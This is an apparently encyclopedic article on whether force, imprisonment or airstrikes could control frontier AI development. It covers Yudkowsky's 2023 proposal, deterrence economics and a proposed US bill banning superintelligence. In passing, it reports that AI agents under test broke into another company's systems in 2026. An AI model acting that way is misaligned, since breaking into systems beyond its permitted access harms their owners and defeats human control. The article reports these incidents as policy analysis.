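# Force, imprisonment and forcible shutdown as ways to control advanced AI

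## What using force against AI development means, and where the idea came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Some researchers, politicians and members of the public fear that this work will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that nobody will be able to control it. Many of them want ordinary regulation. Others think governments should be ready to stop the work by force, which could mean imprisoning developers, switching off systems against their operators' will, or sabotaging or even bombing data centres in another country.

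Regulation also relies on force in this sense, as a last resort. A company that ignores a fine will eventually face a court order, and the police will eventually step in if someone resists that order. A licensing rule for AI can also lead to force, but only after a long series of letters, hearings and appeals. Prison, forcible shutdown and military attack involve few or none of these steps and rely on force directly.

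### Who uses force, and how it works

A state enforcing its own law can use its courts and police to inspect a company, order it to hand over records and keep a building closed for years. This power mostly ends at the border. When a state acts against another state, there is no court or police force above them both. It can use sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes, but the other state can hit back. Private persons have no lawful authority. They can hurt someone or damage a building, as in the April 2026 attacks on the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home*), but they cannot inspect an industry or keep it shut.

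An argument for the use of force by one of these actors rarely applies to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues this at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He writes that lawful force comes from a short list of known sources whose rules people can learn, so anyone who pays their taxes can expect not to meet an armed officer over them. Violence by individuals has no such list or rules. Some of his readers reply that a bullet does the same harm whoever fires it, and that plenty of lawful killing has been wrong. He grants both points. His distinction supports the narrower claim that people can plan their lives around a rule they know in advance, which seems correct.

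It fits attacks between states less well, because a government that refuses to sign a treaty may know the penalty as well as those that signed, but it never agreed to the rule, which others wrote.

Force can work through deterrence or denial, whoever uses it. Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Denial means making the act impossible or useless, whatever the actor wants. Suppose a law sets ten years in prison for training an AI model above a certain size. Developers who stay below the limit because of that threat are deterred. If one exceeds it anyway and the police disconnect the data centre, that is denial.

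Deterrence works only if the developer knows which actions will be punished, believes the punishment will come, and cares more about avoiding it than about what it could gain. A developer who expects ASI to bring enormous wealth or power, or who expects a rival to build it first, may not care enough about the punishment. Denial doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs or priorities, but it does require finding the target, reaching it, and preventing its owner from rebuilding it somewhere else.

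Threats also raise a problem that writers on nuclear weapons have discussed for decades. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) wrote in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, "To deter, there must be some prospect of use," and added that weapons too easy to use could bring highly immoral consequences. Similarly, rivals can ignore a threat to strike a data centre if the government making it would plainly never carry it out, but a government that is too ready to strike may one day do so on bad intelligence.

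### What frontier AI depends on

Whether denial is possible depends on what developers need to build advanced AI. To train a frontier model, engineers write a fairly small program that repeatedly adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting system can hold a conversation or write software. The finished file of numbers is called the model's weights. Training takes a vast amount of processing power, which the field calls compute and which comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers install the chips in data centres, which need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale.

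Chips, buildings and power lines are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can seize, and replacing them takes money and time. Model weights are a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run, so wrecking the data centre that produced them achieves little once a copy exists elsewhere. Published research methods are even harder to take back, since thousands of people have already read them. Skilled researchers fall somewhere in between, because a state can imprison the ones on its territory, but others can emigrate, and students learn the trade every year.

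Of these, Yudkowsky singles out chips as the scarce input. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that there is plenty of land for data centres and plenty of companies that want to build AI, but that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, cannot produce as many as its customers want. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it had meant to buy. He makes a similar argument about people. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his own laboratory, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other firms.

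He bases this on reasoning about how a market behaves, not on measurements, and he may underrate how much a few unusual people or a well-run team can matter for a year or two. He is probably right on the main point, because a rule that governs the chips affects every developer at once, while arresting one developer only slightly reduces the competition the others face.

However, a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective every year, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it. A government that controls chips but not research would have to keep lowering the limit and search for smaller and smaller installations. It would also have to act early, because training a frontier model takes a large concentration of chips that is hard to hide, and no comparable bottleneck remains once training has finished and the weights have spread.

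### The TIME article of March 2023

People had worried about machine superintelligence for decades, but the modern argument over force dates from an article Yudkowsky published in *TIME* in March 2023. That month, a large group of researchers and technology figures had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He expected that building a superhuman AI would kill everyone on Earth unless something changed drastically. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could very reasonably take at least half that long, with no second attempt.

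He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. He wanted the large GPU clusters shut down and a limit on the compute anyone could use for training, which governments would lower as methods improved. States would track every GPU sold and agree to keep the work from moving abroad. He briefly considered exempting systems built only for biology, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

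In the passage that made the article famous, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should be less afraid of war than of a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

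Nearly all of this is denial, because the shutdowns, the ceiling and the airstrike would work even on a government that did not care about threats. The part about diplomacy is deterrence, since he wanted the warning to be so plain that no country would ever test it.

Many readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear attacks. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted both passages accurately but still said he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. It also misreported his proposed limit on computing power as a limit on electricity. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant a strike with conventional weapons. The nuclear risk came from how the other country might retaliate, and he wanted the allies to go ahead even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using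 nuclear weapons first. He has since complained that opponents invented the phrase "bombing datacenters" and attributed it to him, when he had described a last step by governments to protect a ban already in force.

Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the article calls for a nuclear first strike. But his correction does not answer Vice's better argument, that an American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would start a war between nuclear powers. Using a conventional missile for the first strike would not help the people killed in that war. Yudkowsky does not really dispute this. In 2026 he said that if diplomacy failed, he would still destroy an unmonitored data centre in North Korea, which has an estimated fifty nuclear bombs. He thought retaliation was unlikely, and worth risking in any case.

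The disagreement is more about probabilities than manners. For someone who thinks unchecked AI development will almost certainly kill everyone, a strike that removes much of that danger is worth a sizeable risk of nuclear war. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, the same strike could easily add more danger than it removes. Even a very high estimate is not enough to justify a strike, because the benefit depends on how much the strike would reduce the danger. If the builders can start again elsewhere within a year, the strike reduces it very little, and Yudkowsky himself estimates that the world needs decades.

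People who shared Yudkowsky's worries were also divided. Some admired him for stating openly what enforcement might involve. Others feared the article would discredit the whole subject, and several pointed out that bombing a country that never joined a treaty is not treaty enforcement in the normal sense. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare itself ready to strike outsiders, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

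Soon after the article appeared, a reporter brought it up at the White House press briefing of 30 March 2023, without mentioning the airstrikes. The reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" the reporter went on. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had a comprehensive process under way and had published a blueprint on AI and civil rights the previous October.

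### From a magazine article to ordinary politics

MIRI later developed the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting the advance of dangerous capabilities while leaving people free to use current, safe AI applications. In Yudkowsky's summary of MIRI's draft treaty, the expensive chips would go into a limited number of data centres and run only under international supervision. His version keeps an airstrike as the last resort against a government that defies the ban, but inspectors would handle nearly all of the enforcement.

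The institute's researchers do not see threats between states as a substitute for such an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several futures, including one in which countries hold back each other's AI programmes through sabotage and deterrence. It concludes that every future except one with an internationally agreed capacity to halt AI development carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Some of the people most alarmed by AI therefore want force to back up an agreement, but think relying on threats alone would be too dangerous.

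In 2026 the question reached people who had never heard of MIRI. In January Representative Brad Sherman held up a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until national safeguards existed. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) opposed the plan, arguing that it would help America's rivals. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, raised the prospect of prison terms and forced dissolution for AI developers. In July AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of losing control of AI. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, listed possible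 American responses if China were to reach human-level AI first. They included sabotage, cyberattack and, as the final and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. TechRadar reported this in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, whose headline didn't make clear that bombing was the last resort. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, and President Trump responded that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him.

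These proposals differ in who would act and how much harm they would do, but all of them depend on two questions of fact. The first is whether force can stop the work, given that chips are hard to replace but weights, methods and people can turn up somewhere else. The second is whether the threat of force can change what developers and states choose to do, when many of them believe that the prize is immense and that somebody else will take it if they hold back. Force might succeed in one way and fail in the other. A government might frighten every company on its own soil into obedience while the work continues abroad, or it might destroy a rival's data centre but convince the rival to build more.

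## How a threat of punishment changes behaviour, and when it fails

Economists and criminologists have studied for decades how much the threat of punishment changes behaviour. Their research mostly concerns theft, violence, pollution and fraud, and their main reviews don't cover frontier AI developers. A government that wanted to threaten developers would still have to start from these results, because there is little other evidence.

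### The arithmetic of a threat

The usual starting point is a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, available in a later collection as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. In his model, a person breaks the law when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in some other way. Becker saw no need for a special theory of criminal character, because he thought offenders had much the same motives as everyone else but stood to gain and lose different things.

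He wrote the value that a person expects from an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the person places on a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average result, the formula simplifies to Y − pf. If obeying the law would bring him neither gain nor loss, the threat deters him when pf exceeds Y.

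Suppose the owner of an AI company could make $100 million from an illegal training run. The penalty is ten years in prison, which he would pay $600 million to avoid, and he has a 10 per cent chance of conviction. His expected cost is $60 million, so he goes ahead. The government could hire inspectors and double his chance of conviction to 20 per cent, or it could double the sentence to twenty years, which in theory he would pay $1.2 billion to avoid. Either change raises his expected cost to $120 million and deters him.

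Longer sentences seem cheaper than more inspections, because inspectors must be paid and changing a statute costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders responded only to the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment, a government could save money by catching very few people and punishing them severely. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with a low chance of capture. A legislature that wrote long sentences into an AI law but funded no inspectors would be relying on the same reasoning.

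The owner is unlikely to find twenty years twice as bad as ten, because the second decade is so far away. If each year in prison seems a tenth less bad to him than the year before, ten years are as bad as 6.5 years like the first, and twenty are as bad as 8.8. The longer sentence is then only 35 per cent worse, so his expected cost rises from $60 million to $81 million and he still goes ahead. Doubling the chance of conviction would double his expected cost, however heavily he discounted the future.

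Whether heavier penalties or better detection deters someone more depends partly on their attitude to risk. A 20 per cent chance of losing $600 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $1.2 billion have the same average loss. A cautious person fears the second more, so raising the penalty deters him more than raising the chance of detection. The reverse is true of someone who likes risk. Becker knew that experienced judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred crime more than its severity. In his model, that could be true only if offenders liked risk, at least over the range of punishments in use. But the judges may have been right for a different reason, because offenders who heavily discount the future would show the same pattern without liking risk. Founders of AI companies have chosen a risky trade, which is weak evidence that they like risk.

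A threat can also fail because the person underestimates his chance of being punished. If the owner believes his chance of conviction is 2 per cent, the ten-year sentence has an expected cost of $12 million and the twenty-year sentence at most $24 million, both far too little to deter him. His mistake weakens both threats in the same proportion, but an inspector's visit to the data centre may correct it, while a longer sentence will not.

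### Certainty and severity in the evidence

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing. One was a randomised trial with people who owed court fines. The imminent threat of even a short stay in jail made many of them pay, which the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

Longer sentences did much less. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar offenders with one such conviction, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that brought much heavier federal sentences for gun crimes had no visible deterrent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over found no convincing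 fall in offending. In one of them, the young men had noticed the change and raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but their behaviour apparently stayed the same.

The results for policing are more consistent. In one randomised experiment, researchers doubled patrols at the addresses with the most crime, and total crime calls there fell by between 6 and 13 per cent. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, and robbery rose sharply. Fraud rose less. An illegal training run is more like fraud than robbery, because police outside a data centre cannot see what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would need access to records and machines, so a government cannot assume that the benefits of street patrols would carry over to AI.

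Nagin's conclusion is narrower than "certainty beats severity", because nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. Punishment also requires a prosecutor to bring charges, a court to convict and a judge to impose a sentence. The evidence doesn't show that mandatory prison terms deter, even though they make prison more certain after a conviction. Arrest may matter so much partly because people can lose their jobs, friends and standing before a judge passes sentence. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) goes further in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), where it calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". That is a fair summary of the street-crime research, but detection deters only if some penalty can follow, and people in the fines trial paid because they faced jail if they didn't.

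One approach to street crime suits the AI industry unusually well. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called members of youth gangs to meetings and warned them that if any member committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every available legal penalty. Many cities copied the idea, and *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* reviews 24 evaluations of such programmes, none a randomised trial and all but one from the United States. Nagin warns that large early claims for one of the best-known programmes gave way to much more modest ones. Still, only a few companies can train frontier models, so a government could warn each of them by name.

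### What deters companies

Unlike car thieves, companies have lawyers and compliance departments, and the people who decide on an offence may not be the ones punished for it. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of how legal measures affect offending by companies and by employees acting for them. The full text reports 265 eligible studies, while the abstract gives the number summarised as 106. Many studies reported too little data, or measured things too differently, for the reviewers to pool them, so each average rests on only a few studies.

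The table shows average correlations from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. A positive number means offending was lower where the measure was stronger.

| Measure | Who was studied | Results pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment alone | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
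| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several kinds of measure together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several kinds of measure together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no statistically significant effect on individuals or companies. Combinations of measures had a small but statistically significant effect on both. Advocates of mixed enforcement usually stress this result, but a correlation of 0.114 accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in offending. Its confidence interval also overlaps almost completely with the one for punishing companies, so the six studies of combined measures could easily have shown a larger effect than punishment alone by chance. The category covers any mixture of laws,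 penalties and regulatory action, not specifically inspection plus punishment.

Studies of inspections and other regulatory policies conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect (a standardised difference of 0.871), while eighteen correlational studies showed a slight effect in the opposite direction overall. Simpson and colleagues also found that older studies and those with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, which raises doubts about the whole literature. They called their overall findings inconclusive.

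Two years later, some of the same researchers published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. They found a consistent effect only for combinations of measures, and suggested that regular inspections, together with industry cooperation or education, might reduce offending substantially. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) describes a planned update with studies published from 2012 to 2018, which the researchers hoped to report by August 2021, but it contains no new results.

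Corporate punishment might deter so little partly because it often misses the people in charge. According to *Jobs and Punishment*, when American prosecutors reach a leniency agreement with a company, they also prosecute individuals in only 27 per cent of cases. An executive who knows this can reasonably expect the shareholders to pay. Threatening individuals may work better, but the eleven results for individuals in the table don't support this.

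These studies also concern ordinary offences. Almost half of the effect sizes in the 2014 review came from environmental violations and about 30 per cent from financial ones. A company that dumps waste saves some money every year, and the regulator gets a new chance to catch it each time. A training run that led to ASI might happen only once, and the prize would be larger than anything a polluter could gain. I therefore expect the effect of an AI penalty to depend far more on the size of the prize than these averages can show.

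### Threatening an organised opponent

In Becker's model, an offender treats the odds of punishment as fixed, but a large company or a foreign government can study whoever is threatening it, bargain, and test whether the threat is real. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such contests during the Cold War, mainly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Five conditions for a threat to work follow from his argument.

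For a threat to work, the opponent has to know which acts will be punished. Schelling thought simple limits held best, and observed that a ban on all poison gas is much easier to keep than a rule allowing only a little. A ban on training runs above a stated number of operations is fairly clear, but a ban on "dangerous AI" is not, because each developer will decide that its own system is safe. The threatening side must also be able to detect a breach and carry out the punishment.

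Making a threat credible is harder, because carrying it out usually hurts the side that made it. A government that closes its leading AI company loses tax revenue, jobs and perhaps military technology, and the company knows this. Schelling's remedy was for the threatening side to commit itself in advance, so that backing down would hurt it more than carrying out the punishment. An independent regulator with a legal duty to act can partly commit a government in this way. The problem is much worse between states, and it is a serious difficulty for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for rival states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

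Schelling's remaining condition is assurance that obeying will prevent the punishment. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person expects not to be shot after stopping. A developer has little reason to obey if it thinks the government will seize the company anyway or let a competitor take its customers. Tough talk can weaken this assurance, because a politician who promises to destroy the AI industry gives it no reason to cooperate.

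Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means making someone do something, such as abandon work already under way. He considered compellence harder because someone who gives in to a demand does so in public and may fear that more demands will follow, whereas someone who is deterred can claim he never meant to act. A law against training runs much larger than today's would mostly deter. An order to close existing projects would have to compel companies with staff, investors and half-finished models, so it would need a stronger threat or a better offer.

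### When threats fail, and whether AI developers fit

Raising a financial penalty above what someone owns does not strengthen the threat. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $10 million could cause an accident costing $100 million, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution would save society $5 million on average, but it would save the start-up only about $500,000, because the firm cannot lose more than its $10 million. A firm that looks only at its own costs will therefore skip the precaution.

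In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell examined two legal remedies, requiring firms to hold enough assets before they begin or requiring them to buy insurance. Asset requirements may shut out small firms whose work would have been worthwhile. Insurance helps when the insurer can see how careful the firm is, but can make the firm more careless when the insurer can't.

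The largest AI developers can pay ordinary fines and legal damages, but no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Prison can punish people who have no money left, but a prison term can't exceed a life sentence, and it also requires a surviving court. Any penalty meant to prevent extinction therefore has to apply to an earlier step, such as an unlicensed training run, while there is still someone to impose it.

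An offender may also expect that he cannot be punished if he succeeds. Treason carries some of the heaviest penalties in law, but only plotters who fail are punished. Suppose the owner in the earlier example faces a 20 per cent chance of conviction, with an expected cost of $120 million, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his system will make him too powerful to prosecute. His expected cost drops to $84 million, and he goes ahead even if he places no value on the power itself.

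There is little evidence that company heads reason this way. Their firms depend on customers, banks, electricity and chips, so courts can reach them until they have something like ASI. More plausibly, a company could make itself so useful to the government or the armed forces that no one dares to prosecute it. This failure applies best to states, which have no court above them and may see ASI as protection from any retaliation.

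There is much better evidence that developers believe a rival will build advanced AI if they don't. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Anthropic has similarly justified working at the frontier by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-minded developers to be among the leaders. These statements are convenient for the people who make them, but they match how the companies have behaved.

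In Becker's terms, this belief reduces what the developer gets by obeying. If the owner would lose $200 million of existing business to a rival by holding back, the threat has to outweigh $300 million instead of $100 million. The belief also helps to explain why fear of extinction has not stopped people who say they feel it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three kept building. If they expect others to build ASI regardless, stopping would not reduce their own risk of extinction by much, whereas it would let them avoid prison.

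A rule that binds every serious competitor removes most of the $200 million loss, so a moderate penalty might be enough. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, which fits this reading. Their calls could also be public relations, and only a binding rule would show which. A threat against one company leaves the loss in place, as does a national law if the rival that matters is abroad.

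Conviction is the hardest motive to judge from outside. Someone who believes that ASI will cure most diseases may see each year of delay as a moral disaster and be willing to go to prison to prevent it. Punishment can also raise such a person's standing among people who agree with him. Some AI developers talk about their work in these terms, but they also earn a great deal of money from it and have not yet had to choose between the work and their freedom.

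If threats of punishment work anywhere in the AI industry, they will probably work first on employees, who can refuse to take part in a training run or report it to an inspector. A founder with firm convictions cannot train a frontier model without engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers. Most of them have less to gain from any single run than he does, and no prospect of ruling the world if it succeeds. Becker measured the cost of prison partly by the earnings a prisoner gives up, which are large for a well-paid engineer. Such an engineer could also move to lawful work, and an arrest might end that option.

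## Prison terms and forced dissolution for AI developers

The main American plan to imprison people for building advanced AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate and House later that month. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. People who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

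The bill's sponsors were reacting to a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none of the companies had acted on them. A company that breaks such a pledge now suffers little more than embarrassment, but under the bill its executives could go to prison.

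### What the bill would ban

The sponsors narrowed their definition of ASI during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, first applied the term to any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill, their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, described ASI as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that writes, translates and programs about as well as a competent professional could plausibly meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government, even if it is worse than people at most other things. Some press reports still use the older wording because the sponsors had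 not released the full text when they announced the bill, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.

A bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing ASI. It would also ban less capable systems with certain dangerous abilities. Casar's examples were developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans.

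The pause depends on compute instead. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would just cover it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. About 2,900 of them could train this model in 100 days, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $14 million. A frontier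 model costs far more than that, so the pause would affect many companies beyond the leading few. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, but it requires developers to test and report on those models rather than pause.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased models. Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a fault, although the sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set the required rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or try to end it sooner by rushing out weak rules.

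After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval for each model before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, though enforcing such an order if the company refuses is a separate problem.

### Who would go to prison

According to Tom's Guide, the 20-year maximum sentence applies only to certain decision-makers at companies and to individuals who belong to no company, if they violate the law recklessly. The Standard adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. It seems that an executive at an authorised company could go to prison for ordering the work, while an engineer who followed the orders would face the ban.

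The industry ban may be enough to deter engineers, who are probably easier to deter than founders. Some employees already support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A few endorsements are little evidence of what the thousands of other employees think, but they make it more believable that someone inside a company would report an illegal project.

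In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Suppose an executive's staff tell him there is a 15 per cent chance that their next model will be able to automate AI research. He approves the training run, and the model turns out to have the ability. He would probably be guilty under a law against recklessly building such a model, but might not be under a law against knowingly building one, because he expected the model to lack the ability.

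The lower standard suits a technology whose makers often discover what it can do only after they have trained it. But the best evidence against this executive is his own staff's forecast, so he may not ask for one next time. A prosecutor could still argue that he deliberately avoided finding out, but proving that is harder than pointing to a number in a memo.

### Ending a company

The sponsors call their penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Without that power, dissolution could spread the banned model, because a dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and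 the model's weights might be the most valuable of them.

American prosecutors have brought down a large firm without any such law. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in connection with its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Prosecutors became warier of indicting large companies and relied more on leniency agreements. A leading AI company could therefore doubt that any government would dissolve it.

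Dissolution also leaves the government with nothing worse to threaten, so a company that has already committed an offence punishable by dissolution has little reason not to commit a worse one. To avoid this problem, economists recommend marginal deterrence, which means making penalties heavier as offences get worse. The bill also includes withdrawal of a company's authorisation, which the government could use for lesser breaches while keeping dissolution for companies that build ASI. According to the sponsors' summary, however, any entity that tries to violate or get around the pauses and prohibitions would face dissolution.

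### The bill in December 2026

Neither version had become law by December. The Senate bill, S. 5493, had gone to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then. Sanders plans to revive his when the new Congress meets, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

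The bill's chances may be better then. In September, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Democrats won both chambers in November. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. One of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

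Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might vote for it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing this process rather than banning it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that under his proposal, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

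### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors say 20 years in prison is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The table compares their bill with the main nuclear offences and with export-control law.

| Law | Conduct | Required state of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Violating certain bans on advanced AI | Reckless | Up to 20 years |
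| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Handling nuclear material or running a reactor without the required licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or life if the offender meant to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a terrorist group, or a state that sponsors terrorism, to develop weapons of mass destruction | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
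| Export Control Reform Act | Exporting controlled goods without a licence | Wilful | Up to 20 years |

The 20-year figure appears in nuclear law, but for helping a foreign weapons programme. Someone who builds a bomb faces at least 25 years, so the bill is more lenient than its sponsors suggest. The bill is stricter than nuclear law about state of mind, because every nuclear offence in the table requires the offender to act knowingly or wilfully. An executive who misjudged what a model would be able to do could go to prison under the bill, and nuclear law has no close equivalent. An unlicensed training run most resembles running an unlicensed reactor, which normally carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

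Nuclear law provides little evidence that prison would deter AI developers. No profitable private industry has ever wanted to build atomic bombs, and no investor has lost a fortune because the law forbade it. Congress also knew what it was banning when it passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, because the United States had already built and used atomic bombs.

### Prison threats already in force

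People in the United States can already go to prison for selling AI hardware illegally. The country has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In August 2025 federal authorities arrested two people in California on charges of shipping such chips to China through other countries. That December the Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. He faced up to ten years in prison. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China.

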